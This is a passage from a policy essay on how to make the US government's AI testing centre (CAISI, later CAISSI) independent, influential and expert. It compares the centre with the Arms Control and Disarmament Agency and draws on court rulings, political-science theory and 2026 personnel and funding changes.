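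Congress might try to use the existing exception by giving AI duties to the Federal Reserve. Sotomayor asked what would happen if Congress added functions that the early banks never had, and the majority left the question open. The Federal Reserve already imposes penalties on private firms, so the idea isn't absurd. But it was not designed to examine AI, and giving it that job could endanger the independence of monetary policy if the courts objected.

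### Did the ruling end the independent AI agency?

Industry leaders told Congress in 2023 that they supported an independent oversight body for AI, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that would license AI developers. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that Congress can no longer create such a body with commissioners whom the President cannot dismiss at will. He considers the timing bad because the government had recently used its discretion against a single developer, Anthropic. He would therefore have third parties do some of the routine checking and leave the final say to a federal agency.

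MacCarthy thinks the ruling was mistaken but changes little. Presidents already chose the chairs of most commissions, and the chairs set the priorities. Policy at the Federal Communications Commission swung from one administration to the next long before 2026. Expert work can also survive without removal protection. The President can dismiss the head of the FDA at will, but by custom political leaders have left the detailed scientific judgments in drug approval to the agency's specialists.

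MacCarthy is persuasive about general policy but less so about individual cases. Under the old law a chair had one vote, and the President could not dismiss the other members over their votes. MacCarthy concedes that the President now can. This power matters more for frontier AI than for most industries because there are so few developers. A regulator's most important decisions will each be about a single company's model, and the President may have strong views about that company.

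Wilf-Townsend is therefore more nearly right about any agency with the power to license or punish. But the ruling took nothing from existing AI bodies, because CAISI's director had no protection to lose, just as ACDA's had none in 1961. It only removed a design that Congress had discussed for AI but never enacted.

### What can still insulate an AI agency

Congress can still place an AI agency under a board. MacCarthy still favors one for a digital regulator, with five members and no more than three from one party. Several members have to agree before a board acts, and a President who wants to overturn a majority may have to dismiss more than one of them, which gives the press and Congress time to notice. A board can also slow the agency down, which is a problem when a developer plans to release a model next week.

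Party balance gives less protection than it seems to. A law that limits the President's party to three of five seats can't stop the President from removing the other two members. The 2025 dismissals left only Republicans at the FTC, and the commission had two members when the Court ruled. Sotomayor warned that a President could use such dismissals to leave a commission with only its chair.

A quorum rule, which sets how many members must be present before a board can act, could restore some of the balance. On a five-seat board where no party may hold more than three seats, a quorum of four would prevent the board from acting without a member from outside the President's party. If the President dismissed all such members, the board would be unable to act until the Senate confirmed a successor. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums and supermajority votes among Congress's remaining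 options, though it warns that they could keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

A quorum rule protects an AI agency from the President much better if developers need the agency's approval to release a model than if they may release it unless the agency objects. If the agency can only object, a President who opposes regulation can dismiss enough members to break the quorum, and the agency then can't object to any release. Under a licensing law, a missing quorum blocks every release, so the companies will press the President to fill the seats.

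Separate funding helps protect an agency from Congress but gives it little protection from the President. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and the President can't easily dismiss its governors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, but since 2020 the President has been able to dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 its acting director declined the next instalment of funding. An AI agency with guaranteed funds would have the same weakness if its head owed the job to a President who wanted the agency to do less.

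Duties to publish are easier to impose and probably more robust. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require an AI agency to publish its test methods in advance, report results by a fixed date and explain in writing any decision that goes against its staff's findings. The President could still get the decision he wanted, but if it went against those findings, an official would have to sign the explanation.

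The duty works less well when the results are secret. A report on how to make a model help with a cyberattack can't be published, and officials can misuse the same reason to withhold embarrassing findings. Congress could require that its own committees receive the full version, so that at least some people whom the President cannot dismiss would see it.

Most federal employees can challenge a dismissal under civil-service law, so a scientist who runs a test and reports a dangerous result has more job security than the agency's head. Jobs that involve making or advocating policy are an exception, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more positions into that category. An AI evaluator who recommends whether to release a model could plausibly fall under the exception. Testers might keep their protection if other staff made the recommendations.

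The Supreme Court may also weaken this protection. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Slaughter opinion contained "exceptionally broad" language and could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. The majority did not go that far, and an 1886 precedent still lets Congress protect some lower-ranking officers. But the argument that everyone who uses executive power must answer to the President seems to apply to officials below the agency's head as well.

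The remaining option is a body that gathers information for Congress without enforcing anything. The Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and distinguished investigating and informing from the power to sue. The law firm Gibson Dunn also reads the opinion as leaving room for agencies in the legislative branch (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot dismiss him.

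Such an office could test models, publish the results and testify about them, which would let it do much of CAISI's present work with far more independence. Its weak point is access to the models. If a developer refused to cooperate, the office would need a subpoena from Congress or help from an executive agency, because the Supreme Court regards the discretion to sue a private company as executive power.

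The office would also depend on Congress. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on scientific questions. The President could not give that agency orders, but it closed in 1995 after a new congressional majority withdrew its funding.

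## Access: whether an agency's view reaches the people who decide

Independence protects an agency's judgment, but that judgment changes nothing unless somebody with power hears it before deciding. Access has four parts, and an agency can have some without the others:

- A right to attend: the head of the agency has a seat at the meetings where departments settle a common position, up to and including the National Security Council. Someone who only sends a paper can't answer the objections that others raise to it.
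- A right to dissent: if the head of the agency refuses to join a consensus, the issue goes to the President. Otherwise the committee's chair can note the objection and send up the majority's recommendation alone.
- A right to write to the President: the agency's view arrives in its own words, although a cabinet secretary may attach a comment.
- Being told what is going on: the head of the agency learns of a plan or a negotiation while it can still change.

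Congress or the President can write the first three into a statute or a directive. ACDA's officials bargained for versions of them in 1997, when the agency was about to lose its separate status. A right to be told is harder to enforce, because an official who hasn't heard of a secret negotiation won't know to ask about it.

The 1961 Act that created ACDA guaranteed little of this access. It let the President decide whether to arrange for ACDA, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to exchange information, and whether to set up a procedure for hearing the ACDA director's disagreements.

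### Do officials argue from where they sit?

Graham Allison's article "Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis" (1969) gave political scientists a way to think about access. Allison argued that a government's action, which people usually explain as one person's reasoned choice, often results from bargaining among officials with different duties, information and ambitions, and may be something none of them wanted. The bargaining runs through what he called action channels, the regular procedures that determine who takes part, at what stage and with what advantages. One such channel is the clearance of a negotiator's instructions, and an official outside it may have no chance to make even an excellent argument.

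Morton Halperin, who had worked on arms control in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, argued in "Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy" (1974) that officials tend to identify the national interest with the health of their own organisation. His main example was President Johnson's 1967 decision on missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large system to defend against Soviet missiles, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted none. Johnson approved a small one. McNamara announced it as a defence against China, in a speech that mostly explained why a large system would be futile.

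This school of thought holds that officials' policy positions depend on the jobs they hold, or "where you stand depends on where you sit." If that is right, nobody will press for arms control consistently unless their job requires it, which is a good reason to create an agency like ACDA.

Stephen Krasner made the main criticism in "Are Bureaucracies Important?" (1972). The President chooses the heads of departments, decides whom to see and can ignore any committee. Officials therefore have about as much influence as the President allows them, and their beliefs may matter more than the offices they hold. Krasner also objected that the theory gives elected leaders an excuse, because they can blame the bureaucracy for their own choices.

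If the seat matters most, we would expect ACDA to have argued for arms control under every President. If Krasner is right, we would expect its influence to have depended on the President's interest in arms control, and its opinions to have depended on whom he chose as director. ACDA's history mostly supports Krasner, though the fight over the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence for the other view.

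### The treaty and the NATO fleet

ACDA's early access was good but never exclusive. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, to Moscow in 1963 to conclude the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The agency's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, went with him, while the director, William Foster, stayed home.

The harder fight was over the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet that parts of the State Department favoured. Its planners envisaged 25 surface ships with multinational crews, carrying 200 Polaris missiles. They hoped a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet Union would not sign a non-proliferation treaty that allowed such a fleet, so the United States had to choose between the treaty and the fleet.

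By Graham's account, ACDA argued for the treaty "almost single-handedly" inside the executive branch, against strong opposition from the State Department, and the agreement might never have existed without an independent agency. Graham is not a neutral witness, since he later worked at ACDA for many years. He also credits Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, with believing in the agency's role. So although the Act gave Rusk authority over ACDA's director, he let the agency keep arguing for a treaty his own department opposed.

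Foster used that freedom in July 1965, when he argued in *Foreign Affairs* for a non-proliferation treaty even if it somewhat eroded America's alliances. An assistant secretary inside the State Department would probably have had to clear such an article with the European specialists whose policy it attacked.

But Foster negotiated under the Secretary's direction, so he could not offer the Soviet Union a concession on the fleet. Johnson had to make that choice. He stopped pressing the allies to accept the fleet in December 1964, when it had little support in Europe or Congress. The Senate voted 84 to 0 in May 1966 to support efforts towards a treaty. Later that year, American negotiators began to agree with the Soviet Union on language that ruled out transferring nuclear weapons to any recipient, including a jointly owned fleet. The treaty opened for signature in 1968.

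The President's support decided the outcome, and no formal right could have compelled it. ACDA's institutional separation still mattered, because it kept a detailed alternative available during the years when the State Department preferred something else. A unit inside the department could have written the same drafts, but it would have found it harder to keep promoting them after its superiors had chosen the fleet.

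### Kissinger's private channel

Gerard Smith, who became director in 1969, had about as much formal access as the agency ever got. He led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with the Soviet Union, attended the National Security Council's meetings on the talks, and could write to President Nixon. Krepon thinks Smith knew his briefs at least as well as Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser.

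Kissinger chaired the interagency committee that prepared the American positions. Krepon describes him sending government experts "off on analytical tangents" while he conducted the important diplomacy from the White House. He negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on limiting missile defences and agree on some limits for offensive weapons at the same time. Smith, the chief negotiator, learned of the deal about a day before the announcement.

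The secrecy weakened the US bargaining position. Kissinger had left it unclear whether the limits on offensive weapons would cover submarine missiles, which Smith's delegation had been trying to include. The Soviet side used the ambiguity to bargain, and the final agreement allowed it up to 950 missile launchers on 62 modern submarines. Smith argued in his memoir, "Doubletalk" (1980), that the delegation's experts could have prevented such mistakes.

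Kissinger could reasonably defend the private channel because formal talks had stalled, departments leaked and quarrelled, and the channel let Nixon commit himself without first satisfying all of them. Congress approved both SALT I agreements by overwhelming margins. The private channel may well have produced an earlier but somewhat worse agreement.

ACDA had also warned against leaving missiles with multiple warheads unrestricted, and against a nationwide missile defence. The 1972 treaty prohibited a nationwide defence, but neither agreement restricted multiple warheads. Access can't explain the different outcomes, because the White House heard both warnings; Nixon and Kissinger agreed more with the one about missile defence.

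Smith's seat on the Council gave him much less influence because he didn't know what Kissinger was offering Dobrynin. A place inside the State Department would not have helped him, because Secretary of State William Rogers didn't know either, as Krepon notes. When a White House wants to work alone, a standalone agency has about as little influence as a unit inside a department.

In 1975 Congress tried to improve the director's formal position by making the director an adviser to the National Security Council as well as to the President and the Secretary of State. It also required departments to give the director detailed information about major weapons programmes and to send Congress statements on how those programmes would affect arms control. Members soon complained that the statements were too thin to be useful. The director's new right to information applied to weapons budgets, so it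 would not have revealed a private conversation with the Soviet ambassador.

### The cuts after the 1972 election

In 1973 the Nixon White House cut ACDA's budget by nearly a third, and the agency lost a fifth of its staff to dismissals. Graham puts the budget cut at 30 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986), the source for the staff figure, puts it at a third. The two budget figures almost certainly describe the same cut, rounded differently.

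Accounts of the motive differ more. Graham connects the cut to Senator Henry Jackson's criticism of the SALT I agreements. The Christian Science Monitor emphasises Nixon's suspicion of arms controllers and his belief that ACDA was disloyal. Krepon adds that ACDA officials had loyally defended the agreements in public, including their loopholes, and took much of the blame for terms that Kissinger had settled. These explanations are largely compatible. Nixon already distrusted the agency, and a purge let him make a concession to Jackson while giving up little himself.

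Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, said that ACDA would become "a research and staffing agency". A career diplomat replaced Smith, the agency's director, as head of the SALT delegation. None of this required amending the 1961 Act, and the new director had the same legal standing as Smith.

That director, Fred Iklé, was a respected defence intellectual who was sceptical of arms control. Graham credits him with restoring the agency by the mid-1970s. Krepon is less favourable and dates the start of a split inside ACDA to this period, when new analysts who opposed strategic arms control joined colleagues who believed in it. Both accounts can be right, because a sceptical director may have been better placed to win back influence under a sceptical President.

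Iklé's recovery supports one good argument for a standalone agency. Graham points out that a President could push ACDA aside, but its structure stayed in place for a later director to revive. Nixon could cut the agency's budget but could not abolish it without Congress, which regarded ACDA as its own creation and defended it for many years.

### Warnke, and the change under Reagan

Paul Warnke, President Carter's first choice as director, had the access that Smith lacked, without any new legal right to it. He also led the negotiations on a second agreement, SALT II, and was close to Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State. Carter himself wanted an ambitious treaty.

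Access to Carter did not protect Warnke from opposition in the Senate. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, called Warnke's views "screwball". In March 1977 senators confirmed Warnke as director by 70 votes to 29, but as chief negotiator by only 58 to 40, short of the two-thirds a treaty would need. According to Krepon, Warnke's closeness to Vance made him more threatening to opponents of Carter's plans. Warnke resigned in late 1978 to avoid becoming a distraction in the ratification debate. Carter signed SALT II in 1979 but asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

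Krepon, who worked at ACDA in the Carter years, recalls that it "never felt independent", even though its director was then very close to the people in charge. The State Department dwarfed the agency and the Pentagon outmatched it, so it needed State's support and the President's guidance to achieve much.

Early in the Reagan administration, ACDA changed sides and usually joined Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to reach them. The agency's statute and position in government were the same as before, but the President had appointed different people. This counts against the idea that officials' views depend on which agency they work for.

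Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director, also lost the President's favour. In 1982 Nitze, by then a negotiator for Reagan, worked out an informal compromise with his Soviet counterpart on missiles in Europe. Rostow supported it, but the White House rejected it. In January 1983 Reagan dismissed Rostow, who had also quarrelled with conservative senators over appointments.

His successor, Kenneth Adelman, was confirmed after a difficult fight with Democrats who thought he was hostile to arms control. Smith told The Christian Science Monitor in 1986 that ACDA's influence over the previous four years had been "nil, maybe negative", and that arms control sceptics now ran it. Adelman replied that treaties do not guarantee peace, and that the administration had at least persuaded the Soviet Union to discuss real reductions. Reagan's signing of a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles in 1987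 supported Adelman's point about reductions. But the treaty is little evidence of ACDA's influence, because Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, did most to bring it about.

Krepon thinks the agency became steadier under its next two directors, William Burns and Ronald Lehman. Graham counts the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention under Lehman among the agency's achievements. Governments finished negotiating the convention in 1992, under President George H. W. Bush, who wanted a ban on chemical weapons.

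The President's favour thus decided nearly all of these cases. Graham, who defends ACDA's independence, concedes that its directors' effectiveness always depended on personal relationships with the President, the national security adviser and the Secretary of State. Formal status did more for the agency's survival than for its influence. It kept an arms control staff in place through bad years, but it could not ensure that the director would want arms control or that the President would listen.

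### How the AI testing centre lost its place

CAISI has less formal access than ACDA had. Its head reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new name moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The centre kept testing models, though many people had expected it to start promoting AI. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described a wider programme of tests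 with American developers.

By then the centre had already lost a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was out within four days. According to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department picked somebody else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed once it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was then in a dispute. The Post's account explains the speed better, but both could be true, since a department can describe an order from the White House as its own change of mind.

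The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, without giving a reason, it deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the most sensitive testing to other bodies. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They were also to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer a model for up to 30 days of classified testing, according to the Brennan Center.

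A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see. CAISI still had its testers, but officials outside CAISI would set the thresholds.

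That same month Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that this restored Lutnick's standing with the administration, after colleagues had thought he was on his way out. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. An embedded unit can gain access to decision-makers when its department's chief is in favour, but the chief chooses how much of the unit's work to present to them.

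Axios also found that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had become influential although he did not directly oversee AI testing. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it took them to him. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, listened to his warnings about Mythos and the financial system. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had been too slow. This dispute fits Allison and Halperin's view, since a Treasury Secretary worries about banks and a cyber director about his own authority. But Bessent's influence came mainly from other people's trust in him, which is closer to Krasner's view.

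The restrictions on Anthropic's models ended later in June. In July the White House launched another security programme, Gold Eagle, and did not name CAISI among the participating federal bodies, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that relays CNBC's reporting. This omission is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern of that summer.

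Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November.

### Congress asks who is in charge

In a letter published on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

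In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked about the missing leadership and the missing reports. Khanna (2026) was particularly concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

These letters went to different officials. Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and sent Lutnick a copy. Khanna wrote to Lutnick. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that in October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Kratsios and Jay Clayton to ask for more money and technical expertise for the centre. The members may have had different aims, but it was clearly not obvious who controlled the centre.

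The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and kept it private. CBS News reported that it was still unreleased on 10 September. Reuters later wrote that CAISSI plays a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the centre's findings can delay a release or who must receive them. Secrecy may protect sensitive test methods, but it is hard to see why it should cover who is responsible for what.

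The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, but it still issues general guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Such guidance is useful to evaluators and rarely embarrasses a company or a President.

Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, sits inside a government department. A Transformer article arguing for a stronger CAISI describes the British institute as its government's main office for overseeing frontier AI, so being inside a department can't by itself explain CAISI's troubles. British ministers have mostly wanted to hear from their testers, while the White House spent much of 2026 deciding which officials it trusted with the work.

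### The Super Intelligence Force and the move to the White House

The third name came from an executive order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using the old term in December. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. This makes its role with companies clear but doesn't guarantee it access to the President.

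On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the committee of serving officials under Clayton. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* notes that Trump had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before. In Allison's terms, the task force is a new action channel. Because it reports directly to Trump and Wiles, a seat on it would probably be worth more to a testing body than any right it might have within the Commerce Department.

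Eight days later, three senior CAISSI officials were reported to be moving to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, at about the time of Burns's removal. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). None of these reports describes a legal transfer of the centre, so only the reporting lines seem to have changed.

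On one reading, the move will give the testers more influence. They would learn of decisions earlier and could explain a worrying result directly to people who see the President. The centre might also get more money, since Kratsios has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This reading has some support, because in the spring and summer the centre nominally had a department to itself, but other officials made most of the important decisions.

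Critics fear that officials near the President will soften or bury findings to suit politics or the technology industry. A tester who reports that a favoured company's model can help make a bioweapon may face pressure to call the result preliminary. Nobody outside would notice, because the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

The critics' worry is serious, but the White House could already interfere with the centre while it was firmly inside the Commerce Department. It reportedly forced out a director in April, and administration officials stopped the public reports in June. The department did little to protect the centre, so the centre may lose less independence by moving than the critics suppose. Publication would be the best sign of which reading is right. If CAISSI resumes its reports and some of them are unwelcome to American companies, the case for influence will look much stronger.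 If it gets more money but still publishes no reports, that would suggest the White House wants good information for itself, which is useful but gives the public no check on how it uses that information.

### Stassen, ACDA and CAISSI compared

Harold Stassen's White House post in the 1950s is the closest precedent for the move. He and the two later bodies had quite different kinds of access.

| Part of access | Stassen, 1955–58 | ACDA under the 1961 Act | CAISSI, December 2026 |
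|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Yes, with cabinet rank | No guaranteed seat; the President could invite the director | No guaranteed seat |
| Dissent | Could object to Eisenhower in person | Only if the President set up a procedure | No legal right |
| Write to the President | Yes | Adviser to the President, without an explicit right to a private channel | Through NIST and Commerce, or through Kratsios and Cairncross |
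| Be told | Largely, as a member of the President's staff | Only if the President arranged an exchange of information | Depends on the officials above it |

Stassen answered directly to Eisenhower, so he had much better access than the CAISSI officials will have. They will have two superiors between them and the President, with Clayton's task force alongside. Yet Stassen failed because another powerful official ran the diplomacy that his work depended on. CAISSI's leaders could have similar trouble because their laboratory and most of their colleagues belong to NIST, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the NSA helps to run the classified tests. If they move without their staff, they may get meetings more easily but have more trouble producing new results to present.

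SALT I suggests that an agency can also be bypassed while it takes part in the talks. Smith was there throughout, but Kissinger kept ACDA's experts busy while he made the decisions elsewhere. An office near the White House would do little for CAISSI's officials if Clayton, Bessent or Lutnick privately agreed with a developer what would happen to its model. A formal requirement to consult the centre before such a decision, and to record its view in writing, would help more. A determined President could still evade the requirement, but he would leave a gap in the record that Congress could ask about.

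ACDA also had a statute, which protected it when it lost access to decision-makers. Nixon could shrink the agency, but its legal duties were still intact when Iklé took over. Congress has not given CAISI similar protection, and an informal reporting arrangement with the White House can end when the two or three people who made it leave. A later President who wanted the testers' advice might first have to rebuild the centre.

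## Expertise: technical staff, money and sight of the models

Even with a seat at the meeting, an official needs to know something the others don't. In 1962 that might have been whether a seismograph could detect a small underground explosion, and today it might be whether an AI model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Political scientists have a simple model of how valuable such knowledge is to a leader and when the leader should let the expert decide.

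Suppose a minister has to set a policy on AI models, and the result depends partly on something she can't observe, such as how dangerous the models are. The outcome is p + e, where p is the policy and e is the unknown shock. The shock has mean zero and variance s², which measures her uncertainty. She wants an outcome of zero, and her loss is the outcome squared, so large errors count far more than small ones.

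If the minister decides alone, her best choice is p = 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and her expected loss is s². An expert who knows the shock can cancel it, but he may want a somewhat different outcome, b, perhaps because he is more cautious than she is. He will choose p = b − e, so the outcome will always be b and her loss will be b². She should therefore delegate when b² is smaller than s².

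With s² = 9 and b = 2, her expected loss is 9 if she decides alone and 4 if she delegates. Suppose the expert's office is short of money and its tests resolve only 3 of the 9 units of variance. The expert can correct for those 3 units, but the other 6 remain. Her expected loss from delegating rises to 4 + 6 = 10, so she does better to keep the decision.

Delegation is worthwhile only if the expert resolves more variance than b², so this office would have to resolve more than 4 of the 9 units. An expert who shared the minister's aims exactly would be worth using even if she resolved only 3 units, because the minister's loss would fall from 9 to 6. Money therefore matters most for an agency that disagrees with its leader, which leaders are usually least willing to fund.

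The minister might prefer to hear the expert's findings and then decide for herself. That would give her his knowledge without his bias, but only if he reports honestly or she can check his claims. An expert who expects her to decide against him has some reason to exaggerate.

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, showed that surprisingly many results in this literature depend on assuming that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the leader picks. This is a weakness when the delegation model is applied to AI, because a minister who delays an AI model's release probably faces fewer unknowns than one who allows it. And when a tester finds a danger, there may be no available policy that cancels it out.

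### Why officials take the trouble to learn

The simple model assumes that the official is already an expert. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked why he would become one. In their model, a legislature first decides how far an official may depart from the standard policy. The official then chooses whether to make the effort to become an expert, makes policy, and decides whether to stay for a second period even though he could earn more elsewhere. "Zealots" care about the policy as well as their pay, and "slackers" care only about their pay. The legislature can't tell them apart and can't offer a bonus for expertise.

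Gailmard and Patty's model has two possible outcomes. If the legislature gives officials no freedom, nobody learns anything and everybody leaves after the first period. If it gives experts more freedom than beginners, the zealots learn and stay while the slackers leave. Neither outcome produces a corps of neutral experts, because the people who would carry out the legislature's wishes impartially have no reason to study. Robert Lovett worried in 1961 that an arms control agency would attract people devoted to the cause, but on Gailmard and Patty's account, those are the people who would become experts.

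Officials will also put more effort into learning if they are more likely to keep their jobs, because they will have longer to use what they know.

Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to expertise that is worth more inside government than outside it. Taken literally, it implies that staff who advise but never decide have no reason to become experts, because they have no freedom over policy. That is too strong for machine-learning engineers, who can sell most of their skills anywhere. They arrive already trained, and the harder problem is keeping them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) likewise concluded that agencies need quite different personnel policies when private employers value what their staff have learned.

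The other reason is that advisers can have power over decisions if leaders usually follow their advice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguished the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. ACDA had no right to decide on weapons, but its staff drafted treaty language that presidents adopted, and that influence was probably enough to make years of study worthwhile.

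CAISI's staff had less of this in 2026. The White House gave the thresholds for cyber testing to other agencies, and officials stopped the centre's public reports. When the administration argued in June over reopening Anthropic's models, it was Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company, according to Transformer. ABC News reported in November that the centre had lost staff. That fits the theory, but low pay and repeated changes of leadership could also explain it.

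Congress could respond by giving the centre formal powers, but it would be risky to let a few dozen people license frontier models before they have the means to examine them. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, found that politicians have more trouble getting officials to comply with the law when the bureaucracy has little capacity. They were modelling whole governments, so applying the result to one office is a stretch.

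### What ACDA knew, and whom it had to ask

ACDA was tiny compared with the departments it argued with. In the 1990s it had about 250 employees and an annual budget of roughly $40 million, while the Defense Department spent more than $250 billion a year. The Energy Department, which owned the nuclear weapons laboratories, had thousands of weapons scientists.

To make up some of the difference, the agency borrowed serving officers from the armed forces. They understood the weapons and already held security clearances, but they knew that their own services would decide their next promotion. In its early years ACDA also spent much of its budget on contracts with universities, research institutes and companies. Such contracts are easy to cut because nobody on the staff loses a job, and the agency's outside research shrank in the 1970s.

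ACDA needed the Pentagon's help to answer some questions. Their joint programme, Project Cloud Gap, tested inspection methods in the field. In 1967 inspectors watched workers at Atomic Energy Commission plants take apart nuclear weapons, with some fakes mixed in, to find out whether they could confirm that the weapons were real without learning how to build them. Closer access made the fakes easier to spot but exposed more secrets. ACDA could not have run this experiment alone because it had no weapons to dismantle.

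The Pentagon also supplied crucial facts for the test ban talks. Its Vela programme paid for most American research on detecting nuclear explosions. In July 1962 the Defense Department announced that far fewer Soviet earthquakes would resemble explosions than its scientists had thought. American negotiators could then ask for fewer inspections on Soviet soil, and they lowered their demand from as many as 20 a year to seven by early 1963. The finding helped ACDA's case, but the agency had to wait for another department to produce and release it.

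ACDA was in a worse position when the people with the information opposed its policy. In 1978 President Carter wanted to ban all nuclear tests, and ACDA, under Paul Warnke, supported him. The directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories told Carter that they could not vouch for the reliability of American weapons without testing. Three outside scientists wrote to him that summer to disagree: Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos; Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical division; and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Carter still shortened the ban he was seeking, partly because he needed Senate votes for SALT II.

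This episode suggests that a small expert body can't match a weapons laboratory in producing information but can check the laboratory's claims, provided it employs people who know how the laboratory reaches them. The scientists with enough standing to contradict the directors in 1978 had learned the subject by building bombs, and they were not on ACDA's staff.

ACDA trained people who later worked elsewhere. On its last day, 31 March 1999, the official in charge of the merger told reporters that the agency had "spawned several generations of arms control professionals", by then spread across the State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and private groups (*Absorption of ACDA Into State Department*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar, made the same point in a comment on Krepon's essay, and Krepon conceded that he had underrated it. Neither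 man was impartial, since the official was delivering a farewell and Bunn's father had drafted ACDA's statute. But the claim is plausible, because ACDA's staff could spend a career on one treaty. The agency paid for training that benefited the whole government, a benefit that would never have appeared in a review of the agency's own influence.

### Money and people at the two testing bodies

CAISI is much smaller than ACDA was. ARI (2026), an advocacy group's letter to the House, compared the centre's $10 million with $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, so the centre gets about 0.5% of NIST's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow, put its funding for the 2026 fiscal year closer to $15 million. That figure includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the loan covers two years.

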